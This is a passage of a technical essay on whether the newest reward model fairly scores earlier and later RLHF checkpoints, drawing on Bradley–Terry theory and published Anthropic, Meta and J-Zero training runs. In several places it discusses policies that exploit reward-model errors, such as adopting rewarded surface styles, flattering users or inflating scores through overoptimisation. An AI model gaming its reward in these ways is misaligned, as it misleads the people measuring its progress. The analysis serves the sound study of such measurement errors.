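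Real improvement does not rule out bias, however. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had language models judge pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. When the weaker model had written the correct solution, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The study suggests that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. Those judges are now old, and reward models may behave differently, but π_3 could likewise be better than π_2 and still be overrated.

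### Why the scores cannot separate improvement from bias

The newest reward model's scores fit each of the following explanations equally well.

| Explanation | True quality of π_1, π_2, π_3 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, no bias | 0, 0.5, 1.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Some improvement, some bias | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, −0.1, 0.6 |
| π_3 is worse than π_2 | 0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 |

In every row, quality plus error gives 0, 0.5 and 1.4, so scoring more responses would not help us choose between the rows.

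One might hope to estimate the bias statistically and subtract it. A common way to do this for length is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model and fit it together with the quality of each answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a judge's comparisons cannot determine that term. If x is the length of an answer and c is the judge's taste for length, the data reveal only

apparent quality = true quality + c × x

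For any δ, adding δ × x to every answer's true quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. Forty-eight sets of real verdicts contained no information about how to divide apparent quality between true quality and c × x, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software will still return an answer, because the fitting procedure includes an assumption, usually that true quality is uncorrelated with length. When that assumption fails, the correction removes real quality. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer ones higher, the method found 52% of the best summaries before correcting for length and 43% after. For recency bias, the feature to correct for would be the round number. The correction would then assume that quality is uncorrelated with the round, meaning that the model has not steadily improved, which is what the team is trying to find out.

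More informative comparisons can help even when adding comparisons of the same kind cannot. Xu and colleagues presented the same content in a short and an elaborated version. The two versions had equal true quality by construction, so any preference came from the judge's taste. These comparisons determined c, and did so more precisely as they added content. A team could similarly rewrite π_1's answers in π_3's style and see how many points R_3 adds. This would measure only the part of the error due to style, and the rewriting might itself improve the answers.

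### Measurement invariance

Test theory has a name for the property that a progress curve needs. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the underlying trait, g is the group and F is the distribution. For a progress curve, X is the reward model's score, ξ is the true quality of a response, and the groups are the checkpoints. If we know how good a response is, learning which checkpoint wrote it should not change the score we expect. Recency bias violates this condition because responses from later checkpoints score higher than equally good responses from earlier ones. A curve of averages doesn't require full invariance,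 since a scorer could be noisier on π_1's responses than on π_3's and still get both averages right.

Sühr and colleagues discuss benchmarks that claim to measure traits such as intelligence. They argue that researchers can't assume invariance between language models, especially when developers have fine-tuned the models to different degrees on different data. Checkpoints from successive rounds of RLHF differ in this way.

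When one question on a test violates invariance, psychologists speak of differential item functioning. For example, a vocabulary question about sailing may be easier for children from coastal towns than for equally able children from elsewhere. The equivalent for raters is differential rater functioning, and Sachdeva and Boudol measured it in their nine language models. Their model predicts how readily a rater chooses the more hateful of two neighbouring answers to a survey question:

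log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the answer − adjustment for this rater and this target group

The severity term is again the wrong zero point, because it applies to everything the rater scores. The last term, the counterpart of recency bias, is zero if the rater scores comments about a particular group, such as Muslims or gay people, as its general severity predicts. Nine raters and 14 target groups gave 126 such terms, of which 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted.

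The researchers could estimate these terms because they had first fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question using human ratings alone. Otherwise, a tendency shared by all nine models would have looked like a property of the comments. Agreement between the models would not have revealed this tendency. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely with one another even though they used the answer scale in a disordered way.

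Reliability checks that use no human ratings have the same limitation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first tests whether a judge stays consistent when its instructions are reworded, then compares it with people. A reward model that always gave π_3 an extra 0.7 points would be consistent, so the first test would not detect the bias.

None of these studies uses successive checkpoints of one model as its groups, but the same design would apply. The reward model would replace the rater, the checkpoints would replace the target groups, and human ratings of responses from every round would be the standard for comparison.

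## Why the newest reward model may favour or penalise recent checkpoints

As the previous section showed, adding a constant to every score from one round does not change the training loss on same-round pairs, so training never pushes that constant up or down. But the reward model still puts a definite gap between the scores of old and new checkpoints, and that gap must come from something other than the comparisons.

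### What the comparisons leave open

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with proving when paired comparisons determine a unique set of scores. Ford's condition, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* states for sports teams, is that however the teams are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition using a graph with an arrow from each team to every team it has beaten. There must be a route along the arrows from any team to any other. Two football leagues that never play each other fail this condition, so their results can rank the teams within each league, but we can't tell from them which league is stronger.

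*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the ranking site Chatbot Arena, simulated what happens when this condition fails. It gave seven hypothetical models true ratings between 1000 and 1450 and ran 2,000 contests. When any model could be paired with any other, the Bradley–Terry ranking matched the true one. When the simulation restricted the pairings so that the comparison graph was disconnected, the ranking was wrong for the four weakest models.

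*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that Chatbot Arena had over 26,000 contests per model, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. When every response appears only once, a dataset of N responses consists of N/2 pairs that share no responses. Reward models still work because they predict scores from features of the text instead of fitting a separate score to each response. The paper traces this approach back to a 1973 method for Bradley–Terry models with known covariates.

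The features can also join the rounds, but only partly. Take the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of features:

R(response) = w · φ(response)

between-round offset = w · (average φ in the new round − average φ in the old round)

Here φ is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. A comparison gives information about w only through the difference between its two responses' features. Suppose π_3's responses average 100 words more than π_1's, and same-round pairs show that people value 100 extra words at 0.2 points. Length then contributes 0.2 to the offset, an estimate the data support. But in the earlier example, all of π_3's responses have an opening summary and none of π_1's do, so the weight for opening summaries doesn't affect any same-round prediction. Under plain gradient descent, that weight stays at its random initial value. If training penalises large weights,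 it shrinks to zero.

In a deep network, features change during training, and the representation of "opens with a summary" probably overlaps with that of "well organised", a quality that does vary within rounds. So an opening summary will add something to the score, but the amount depends on pretraining and chance as well as on people's choices. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model's extrapolation away from its labelled data as "learned rather than observed".

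Keeping old comparisons does not by itself solve this. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, even a reward model trained on all the batches so far had no training pairs with responses from different rounds. Training on all the batches still produced the best policies, so a reward model can be very useful for training without direct evidence of how the rounds compare.

### Cross-round pairs and the price of a style

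Comparisons between responses from different rounds supply the missing evidence, and some developers, including Meta, do sample from old and new models together. If the newer response wins a share p of these pairs, the single offset that fits best is

offset = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 80%, this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The reward model has to base the 1.39 points on features of the text. The newer responses may be more accurate, better organised and full of headings, but headings are easier to detect than accuracy. If the model learns only to recognise the new style, it adds 1.39 points for that style and still correctly predicts that newer responses win 80% of the time.

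This is right on average for these two rounds but can be badly wrong for single responses, because a newer response with headings gets the same 1.39 points whether its answer is right or wrong. The average can also be off if the win rate varies between prompts. Suppose the newer response wins 65% of the time on half the prompts and 95% on the other half. The overall win rate is still 80%, but the true leads are 0.62 and 2.94 points, which average 1.78 rather than 1.39.

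The problem is more serious for the next policy. Suppose π_2 introduced the style and π_3, trained against this reward model, uses twice as much of it without getting any better. If the reward model's score rises in proportion to the style, π_3 will still score higher than π_2.

| | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the new style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True quality | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Score | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

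The scores imply that people would prefer π_3 to π_2 80% of the time, but they would actually be indifferent. This error occurs even though the labels are correct and the training data includes cross-round pairs. The same shortcut can also lower a recent checkpoint's score. If π_3 were as accurate as π_2 but wrote in plain paragraphs because the developers had asked for them, it would lose the 1.39 points it deserved.

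Reward models rely on surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features such as verbosity and found that, on average, they correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people.

To update a reward model without new human judgements, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, paired responses written before and after a stage of policy training and always labelled the newer one the winner. They justified this by noting that the policy had just trained to score higher under the current reward model. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per round would have no finite estimate from such data, since the newer side wins every comparison and the score gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), grows without limit as its win probability p approaches 1. In practice the scores stayed finite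 because the team trained for one epoch, restarted from the original reward model each time and mixed in older preference data. They also dropped pairs where the old reward model scored the newer response lower by more than a standard deviation.

The updated reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, and the net gain came entirely from reasoning questions. With GPT-4 as judge, the policy's length-controlled win rate against a fixed opponent also rose, from 23.1% to 54.1%, so the labels were probably right about the winner more often than not. But this reward model's scores can't show that the later policy was better, because its training labels were based on that assumption. The size of the lead it gives the later policy also depends on details like the number of training steps.

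### From better fitted to more generous

The usual argument that the newest reward model favours recent checkpoints goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the newest reward model's training data comes from recent policies.
2. A reward model is most accurate on the kind of responses that dominate its training data.
3. Responses from old checkpoints look different from recent ones.
4. So the newest reward model scores old responses too low.

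Premise 1 depends on what developers do with old comparisons. If they discard them, R_4 learns only from π_3's responses. If they keep four batches of equal size, each of π_0 to π_3 supplies a quarter of the data, so none dominates.

Premise 2 is reasonable as a general tendency, but Anthropic's final preference model was more accurate on comparisons from the initial model than on those from later models.

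The third premise depends on where each round of policy training starts. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from π_0 every round with continuing from the latest policy. The policy's distance from π_0 grew over the rounds when training continued from the latest policy. With restarts, π_1 and π_4 were each trained from π_0 in a single run, though the two runs could still have moved the policy in different directions.

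Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a reward model can make larger errors on old checkpoints without scoring them too high or too low on average. Suppose R_4's errors are about +0.2 or −0.2 points on π_4's responses and +1.5 or −1.5 on π_1's, with both signs equally common. R_4 is much less accurate on π_1, but its average error is zero for both checkpoints, so the progress curve is correct. If the errors on π_1 were +1.5 and −0.5 instead, R_4 would still be less accurate on π_1 than on π_4, and it would also overrate π_1 by 0.5 points on average.

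The newest reward model may score an early checkpoint too high, because its predictions may shift toward a middling score on unfamiliar responses. Suppose π_1's responses truly average one point below the middle and π_4's average half a point above it. If R_4 scores π_4 correctly but places π_1 only half a point below the middle, the measured gain is 1.0, while the true gain is 1.5.

Moreover, if premise 2 refers to accuracy or loss on same-round pairs, it has no bearing on the offset between rounds.

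To conclude that the newest reward model favours recent checkpoints, we need another premise, such as that it gives low scores to unfamiliar text, or that it overvalues features that are more common in later checkpoints' outputs. Either could be true of a particular reward model, but the second is more plausible because policy training reinforces features that the reward model overvalues.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

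*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, gives the best theoretical support for premise 2. It is the source of the earlier point that a reward model fitted to π_0's responses does not converge to the best reward model for a later policy, even with unlimited comparisons, which makes it an inconsistent estimate of that model.

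If one setting of the reward model's parameters were right for all responses, it would be best for every policy and the problem would disappear. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves a closely related theorem: whenever no Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which policy generated the responses used to fit it.

Suppose people like responses of 200 words best, and quality falls by one point for every 100 words above or below that. Suppose also that a reward model can only add or subtract points in proportion to length. Responses from π_0 are between 50 and 150 words long, so a reward model trained on them learns to add a point for each extra 100 words. A policy trained against that model overshoots and produces responses of between 250 and 350 words. A reward model trained on these new responses learns to subtract a point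 for each extra 100 words, and both reward models are perfectly accurate on their own data.

Collecting fresh comparisons from the later policy would fix the problem for that policy, but it costs money. Ackermann's team instead reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that the current policy π would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair of responses A and B is

w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π_0(A) × π_0(B)]

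where π(A) is the probability that π gives response A to the prompt. If A is twice as likely under π as under π_0, and B three times as likely, the pair counts six times. Averaging the weighted loss over π_0's responses gives the same result, in expectation, as averaging the ordinary loss over π's. This works because the chance that people prefer A to B cancels from the ratio, which assumes that the same people, with the same standards, would judge both sets of responses. It also requires π_0 to give every response that π might write some chance of appearing, which language models technically satisfy.

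The weights add noise to the estimate. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and weights become very large on long texts. If two responses are each 106 tokens (word pieces) long, as in the paper's chatbot experiments, and the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^212, or about 600 million. The paper therefore raises the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into about 1.02. It also uses a mixture of the two policies in the denominator, which compresses the weights further.

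The first test of the method used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model. The first reward model was accurate near the initial policy but not in the region the policy moved to during training, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with unflattened weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and after three iterations the policy was close to optimal.

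The language-model experiments used a gold reward model to label 278,496 pairs, all from the initial model. With a 1-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, ordinary PPO averaged a 62.9% win rate against reference summaries over three runs, and the corrected method, which retrained the reward model twice, averaged 73.6%. The other summarisation models also improved, most of all a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 47.3% to 75.4%. Gains on chatbot instructions were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, replaced the gold reward model for both labelling and evaluation, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

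However, it isn't clear how much of this comes from the weights, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-run comparison, PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so most of the gain from the first retraining appeared without any change to the reward model. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 made no consistent difference, with win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%. Because the weights were so flat, I would trust the mathematics and the toy problem more than the language-model results as evidence about reward-model accuracy.

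All of these experiments apply an old reward model to a newer policy. Scoring old checkpoints with the newest reward model does the reverse, so the paper's implications for it have to be inferred. The inconsistency should apply in both directions, but the mathematics doesn't require the resulting error to be negative. In the length example, the newer reward model fits the later policy perfectly but is still biased against it. It deducts a point for every 100 words, so it scores the old policy's 100-word responses two points above the later policy's 300-word ones, although people would rate them equally.

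A team could also use importance weights in the other direction, reweighting π_3's comparisons to resemble π_1's. But the weights would be just as unwieldy, and a team that kept its old comparisons could train on those instead. Reweighting pairs from the same round also adds no direct evidence about the offset between rounds.

### What raises recent scores

Going forward in time, the errors have a likely direction, because the policy trains to raise a score that includes them. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward, and rescales. They point out that a small average error on the original policy's responses does not guarantee a good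 result, since this weighting can magnify mild errors where the reward is high. Their analysis concerns an idealised network with Gaussian inputs, but we can use the weighting formula to estimate the direction of the bias.

Write e_k for R_k's error on a response, that is, its score minus the true quality. Suppose each round starts again from π_0, training is gentle (β is large), and errors are unrelated to quality. Then, to a first approximation, training against R_j changes the average error under R_k by

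Cov(e_k, e_j) / β

where the covariance is taken over π_0's responses to a prompt. For π_3 scored by R_3, this is the variance of R_3's errors divided by β, which is always positive. For π_1 scored by R_3, it depends on how far R_1 and R_3 make the same mistakes. The recency bias between them is

[Var(e_3) − Cov(e_3, e_1)] / β

If the two reward models' errors have the same variance, R_3 never understates π_3's lead, and it overstates it unless the errors are identical. For example, with a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.2, R_3 overstates the lead by 0.3/β. Real training usually changes the policy more than the formula assumes, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

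No policy on a curve that ends at π_3 was trained against R_4, but R_4 may share most of its comparisons with R_3. If the shared data lead both models to overrate confident answers, Cov(e_4, e_3) is positive, and R_4 still inflates the score of π_3, which was trained against R_3. A scorer whose errors are independent of R_3's would remove this effect.

There is some evidence that training of this kind inflates scores even under other reward models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used five reward models to score many chat models' responses to 805 questions, then compared the average scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. The scores and ratings agreed well overall, but the reward models overrated some chat models, all of which had gone through preference optimisation. In the most extreme case, one reward model's scores implied that a version of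 Google's Gemma 2 would beat GPT-4o-mini at least 32 percentage points more often than the Elo ratings implied.

Zhu's team then estimated the constant they would have to add to the overrated model's scores for its win rate to match the one implied by its Elo rating. This constant corrects an offset between two policies, the same kind of error that distorts a progress curve. However, the models in the study came from different developers, and the Arena's voters used different prompts, so the size of the effect may not be the same for successive checkpoints.

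A reward model's starting weights may matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. If a team builds each new reward model from its latest policy, the newest reward model might favour responses from recent checkpoints. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every reward model from the same weights.

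### What lowers them

Once annotators have compared π_3's responses, R_4 can learn to penalise the bad behaviours that π_3 learned because R_3 rewarded them. R_4's errors in the formula above may then be negatively correlated with R_3's, which would make π_3 score too low. R_4 may also fail to penalise old checkpoints for faults that no longer appear in the data.

Suppose 30% of π_1's responses contain invented references, which lowers the true quality of each of those responses by two points. π_3 never invents references, and the team trains R_4 only on π_3's responses, so R_4 has no comparisons that teach it to penalise invented references. If it doesn't penalise them, it overrates π_1 by 0.6 points on average. Suppose also that 40% of π_3's responses flatter the user, which lowers their true quality by half a point, but R_4 deducts a full point. R_4 then underrates π_3 by 0.2 points on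 average. Together, these errors make the improvement from π_1 to π_3 look 0.8 points smaller than it is.

Some newer reward models have overcorrected for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older reward model rewarded the extra length. Several newer ones, trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for length, penalised it and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Reward models like these penalise old and new checkpoints alike if they write long answers.

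The same study found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. If developers teach a later checkpoint to admit doubt, a scorer with this bias could penalise this improvement. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise responses that resemble particular language models' writing. Removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but did not work well for writing style. A team could therefore correct for length and still have a scorer that reacts to the style of one round's responses.

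### Changes in the people and the prompts

Annotators who spend months reading good responses may come to expect more. In same-round comparisons, they choose only which response is better, so lowering their ratings of both by the same amount wouldn't change their choice. Higher expectations affect the reward model only if they change how annotators weigh one feature against another, for example by making accuracy matter more than friendliness. In cross-round pairs, annotators may also prefer the newer style partly because they are used to it, which would directly raise the between-round offset.

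*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how an annotator's condition, such as strain from distressing material, might affect the labels. In its model, annotators' preference probabilities depend on their state, and the reward model learns from the average over those states. If the states vary independently around a stable average, they act as noise, which more labels can reduce. If one state becomes more common for a long period, collecting more labels does not remove its effect.

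For example, suppose rested annotators choose a careful response over a breezy one 70% of the time and strained annotators do so 40% of the time. If 20% of round 1's labels come from strained annotators, the careful response wins 64% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.58 points. If the share rises to 60% by round 4, it wins 52%, a lead of only 0.08. A reward model trained on round 4's labels would therefore score careful checkpoints about half a point lower, relative to breezy ones, than a model trained on round 1's. This would favour recent checkpoints if the policies had become breezier and old ones if they had become more careful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it in any preference dataset. A team could check for any change in its annotators by having current ones relabel a sample of old pairs.

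The prompts can change as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models whose strengths differed between two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The contests used mostly the first type at the start, then shifted towards the second. D retired halfway through, so its record mainly reflected the tasks it was bad at, and the final ranking placed it too low. An old checkpoint is in the same position if developers stop collecting comparisons of its responses before users' requests change. With different win rates, though, retirement could just as easily have kept D from being tested on the tasks it was worst at.

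## What published multi-round training runs show

The mechanisms in the previous section can raise or lower a recent checkpoint's score, so we need real training runs to measure the net error. Anthropic described such a run in 2022 and Meta another in 2023. Their models are long out of date, but both teams compared their reward models' scores with human judgements. Some systems from 2026 retrain the scorer much more often, without new human labels.

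### Anthropic's three sets of comparisons

Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The base set has 44,000 comparisons of responses from an early model with 52 billion parameters. For the next 52,000, the early model usually wrote 16 responses at a time and an early preference model picked the best. The last 22,000 compare responses from RLHF models, which the team replaced about once a week for roughly five weeks.

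Bai and colleagues then used their final preference model, trained on all three sets, to score held-out responses from each stage. Scores rose from the base model to rejection sampling, and again to the RLHF models. This resembles a progress curve under the newest reward model, except that crowdworkers wrote different prompts at each stage. An earlier preference model, trained on base comparisons that the final one also used, had selected the rejection-sampled responses for their high scores. Any mistake the two models shared would therefore raise the scores of those responses.

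A change of prompts can even make scores fall over time instead of rising. Meta asked its annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. When the team scored responses to each batch's prompts, the maximum and median scores fell from earlier batches to later ones, and *Llama 2* gives the harder prompts as the likely reason.

Anthropic's final preference model was most accurate on the oldest comparisons. Its accuracy was 74% on the base set, 70% on the rejection sampling set and 67% on the set from the RLHF models. If the paired responses in the later sets are closer in quality, that could explain the whole decline. If a model is perfectly calibrated and every pair in a set has the same score gap, these accuracies correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71 points.

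Meta's helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators had called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Such pairs became much more common in the later batches, as the models improved.

The final preference model's training data included some direct comparisons between different models. Anthropic's interface could show responses from two different models, and the snapshots available at the same time included some from different weekly iterations. The team also added the comparisons it used for ranking models to the training data. Any comparisons between the base model and other models probably came from this ranking data, because the base set contained only the base model's responses.

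### Where the preference model and the crowdworkers disagreed

The most useful evidence is in an appendix to Anthropic's paper. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the final RLHF run, including its starting model. At every turn of a conversation, two snapshots each wrote a reply and the crowdworker chose one. The team converted these choices to Elo ratings, where one point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points. The ratings rose during training, but by significantly less than the preference model had predicted.

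To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared four measurements of the same snapshots:

1. **Prediction from held-out prompts.** Each snapshot writes one reply to an existing conversation, and the team converts the preference model's average score to Elo points.
2. **Average score in live conversations.** The preference model scores the replies that the crowdworkers saw.
3. **The preference model's choices in live conversations.** The team counts the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the winner and calculates Elo ratings from these wins.
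4. **The crowdworkers' choices.** The team calculates Elo ratings from what people picked in the same conversations.

Each measurement differs from the one before it in only one respect, so Bai and colleagues could divide the gap between the prediction and the human ratings by cause. They attribute "a significant proportion" of the gap to the move from held-out prompts to live conversations, but they do not give a percentage. Replacing average scores with choices made little difference. The rest of the gap comes from pairs of replies that the preference model and the crowdworkers ranked differently.

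Only this last part is recency bias as defined earlier. If crowdworkers chose a late snapshot over the starting model 60% of the time and the preference model chose it 70% of the time, the Elo leads would be 70 and 147. The preference model would then have overstated the late snapshot's lead by 77 Elo points, which corresponds to 0.44 points of reward.

Comparing the preference model's choices with people's choices can exaggerate the bias, because the model always picks the higher-scoring reply and people are less consistent. If every late reply led by 0.4 points, the model would pick the late snapshot every time, while people whose preferences matched its scores perfectly would pick it only 60% of the time. This probably didn't distort Anthropic's result much, since the preference model's choices and its average scores gave similar ratings.

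The fixed chat prompts discussed earlier cause a separate problem, because live tests use different conversations. In a live test, both snapshots continue a conversation that contains the better reply from each earlier turn, whichever snapshot wrote it. The weaker snapshot therefore continues from some of the stronger one's replies, which may make the two look more alike. Even a perfectly accurate scorer could find different gains on the two kinds of conversation, so the gap between a progress curve and a live human test may not all be scoring error.

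All these snapshots came from a single RLHF run, which trained against the same preference model that scored them. The remaining disagreement is therefore evidence of bias within a round, which overoptimisation could have caused. We can't infer from it how the preference model would have scored the RLHF models from earlier weeks.

### Evidence that the later models were better

Some of the rise in Anthropic's scores was real. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with the newest data to those trained without it. But the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one preference model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. They then used identical settings to train a policy against each preference model, and had crowdworkers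 compare snapshots of the two policies.

The crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on all three stages. Because people did the judging, a reward model's bias could not have inflated this result directly. The changes in the crowdworker pool mentioned earlier may complicate it.

The experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons make a preference model more useful for training. But even if the model is useful for training the next policy, its scores can still be an inaccurate measure of how far that policy is ahead of an old one.

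### How much of Meta's data was recent

In *Llama 2*, Meta kept its old comparisons, but recent ones still made up much of the total because the weekly batches kept growing. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. We calculate from the paper's batch sizes that the last three batches supplied 45% of the 1.4 million comparisons, while the first five together supplied 10%. These figures combine helpfulness and safety data, which Meta used in different proportions to train two separate reward models. Even so, a team that keeps all its comparisons can end up with a reward model trained on very little data from early checkpoints.

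The responses also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, so a reward model that rewarded length too much or too little would mismeasure the gains between versions.

Meta also built its reward models from chat-model checkpoints, so that a reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model. This should help the reward model detect false claims, but it could also cause the bias towards related models that *RewardBench 2* found.

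### Meta's progress curve against ChatGPT

For Llama 2, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5, and first compared the candidates for each using the latest reward models. To check these scores, three annotators rated each response in a test set on a seven-point scale. The reward models' average scores rose with the human ratings, and the team concluded that the models were well calibrated overall. *Llama 2* groups these results by rating, not by model version, so a reward model could appear well calibrated and still score V5's responses slightly higher than equally good responses from V1.

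The published progress curve shows the win rate of each version of Meta's chat model against ChatGPT, on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. Judged by Meta's own reward models, the chat model was ahead on both sets after V3. The team acknowledged that these reward models might favour Meta's model, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. The win rates were lower with GPT-4, but the latest version's was still above 60%.

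The results were closer with human raters. On a separate set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, so it won about 53% of those that had a winner. Because the prompts differed, we can't treat the gap between this 53% and GPT-4's 60% as GPT-4's error, but the ordering suggests that the in-house reward models overrated the model.

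Favouring the home model is different from favouring its later versions. Suppose Meta's reward model has an average error of e_k on version k and e_C on ChatGPT. Then

measured lead of version k = true lead + e_k − e_C

When we subtract one version's lead over ChatGPT from another's, the reward model's error on ChatGPT cancels, leaving only the difference between its errors on the two versions, as in the earlier formula for measured gain. If the reward model gives every Llama 2 version an extra 0.5 points, all the win rates against ChatGPT are too high, but the gains between versions are correct. To find recency bias, we would need to know whether the amount by which the reward model overrated each version, compared with a trusted judge, grew from V1 to V5.

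Meta plotted the versions' win rates under both its own reward models and GPT-4, so in principle we can compare how steeply the two curves rise. We should convert the win rates to log-odds first, because moving from 50% to 60% takes a smaller improvement than moving from 85% to 95%. Suppose the win rate rose from 45% to 75% under Meta's reward models and from 40% to 62% under GPT-4. The log-odds gains would be 1.30 and 0.90, a difference of 0.40. Even then, the difference could come from errors in GPT-4's verdicts, for example if noise had flattened its curve.

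The report's discussion also does not specify which versions of the in-house reward models produced the curve. If the final reward models judged every version of the chat model, the curve shows scores from the newest reward model. If each version was compared with ChatGPT using its own round's reward model, the standard changed at every point. In either case, the arbitrary zero of the reward scale would not matter, because the same reward model would score both sides of each comparison.

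### A skill that got worse while the average rose

The third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat (V3) was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, even though the models were improving overall. Meta's team noticed this by reading the outputs. Through V3, the team trained each version only on the highest-scoring responses from the version before it. Later versions also trained on top-scoring responses from older models. The team reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

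This may not be recency bias. If rhyming poems make up 2% of the prompts and lose a full point each, the average falls by only 0.02. Gains on other prompts can easily outweigh that, so an accurate reward model would still show progress. The reward model would be biased only if it took off too few points for the bad rhymes.

The fix may be weak evidence against a general bias towards new outputs. If the team used the latest reward model to choose among old and new responses to the same prompt, that model must have ranked enough of the older models' poems highly for the skill to return. But if the team reused responses that earlier reward models had picked, the fix is not evidence about the latest one.

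Meta had a more direct check for regressions. In each new round of annotation, the team sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one, which gave it human choices between neighbouring versions on fresh prompts without extra annotation. Testing for recency bias requires cross-round pairs like these, although they connect V5 to V1 only through the versions in between. The report doesn't give the resulting win rates or compare them with the reward models' predictions for the same pairs.

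### Judges that change every iteration

More recent systems update the judge in the same loop that trains the policy. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models together. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge, which is a Bradley–Terry reward model, scores the answers. The Challenger is trained to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly, and the Solver is trained to score well. In the main experiments, the Challenger and Solver start as the same 4- or 8-billion-parameter model, and the Judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model.

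After each iteration, the Judge trains on new pairs of answers, with no human labels. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer questions. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's direct answer. All the responses come from the latest Challenger and Solver, but each Judge starts from the previous Judge's parameters, so it may retain some of what earlier Judges learned.

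Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge to check the labels from the run with the 4-billion-parameter models. Claude rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration but about 70 to 80% in later ones, so many of the early labels were probably wrong.

Despite these labels, the Judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models that is separate from the training loop. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, but fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy pairs, in which the better response does.

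A rough calculation helps to interpret this pattern. Suppose the log-odds of a correct ranking equal a quality effect plus a style effect on easy pairs, and the quality effect minus the style effect on hard pairs. Solving for the two effects gives:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Quality effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Judge | 97.40% | 85.08% | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| Last Judge | 96.66% | 89.85% | 2.77 | 0.59 |

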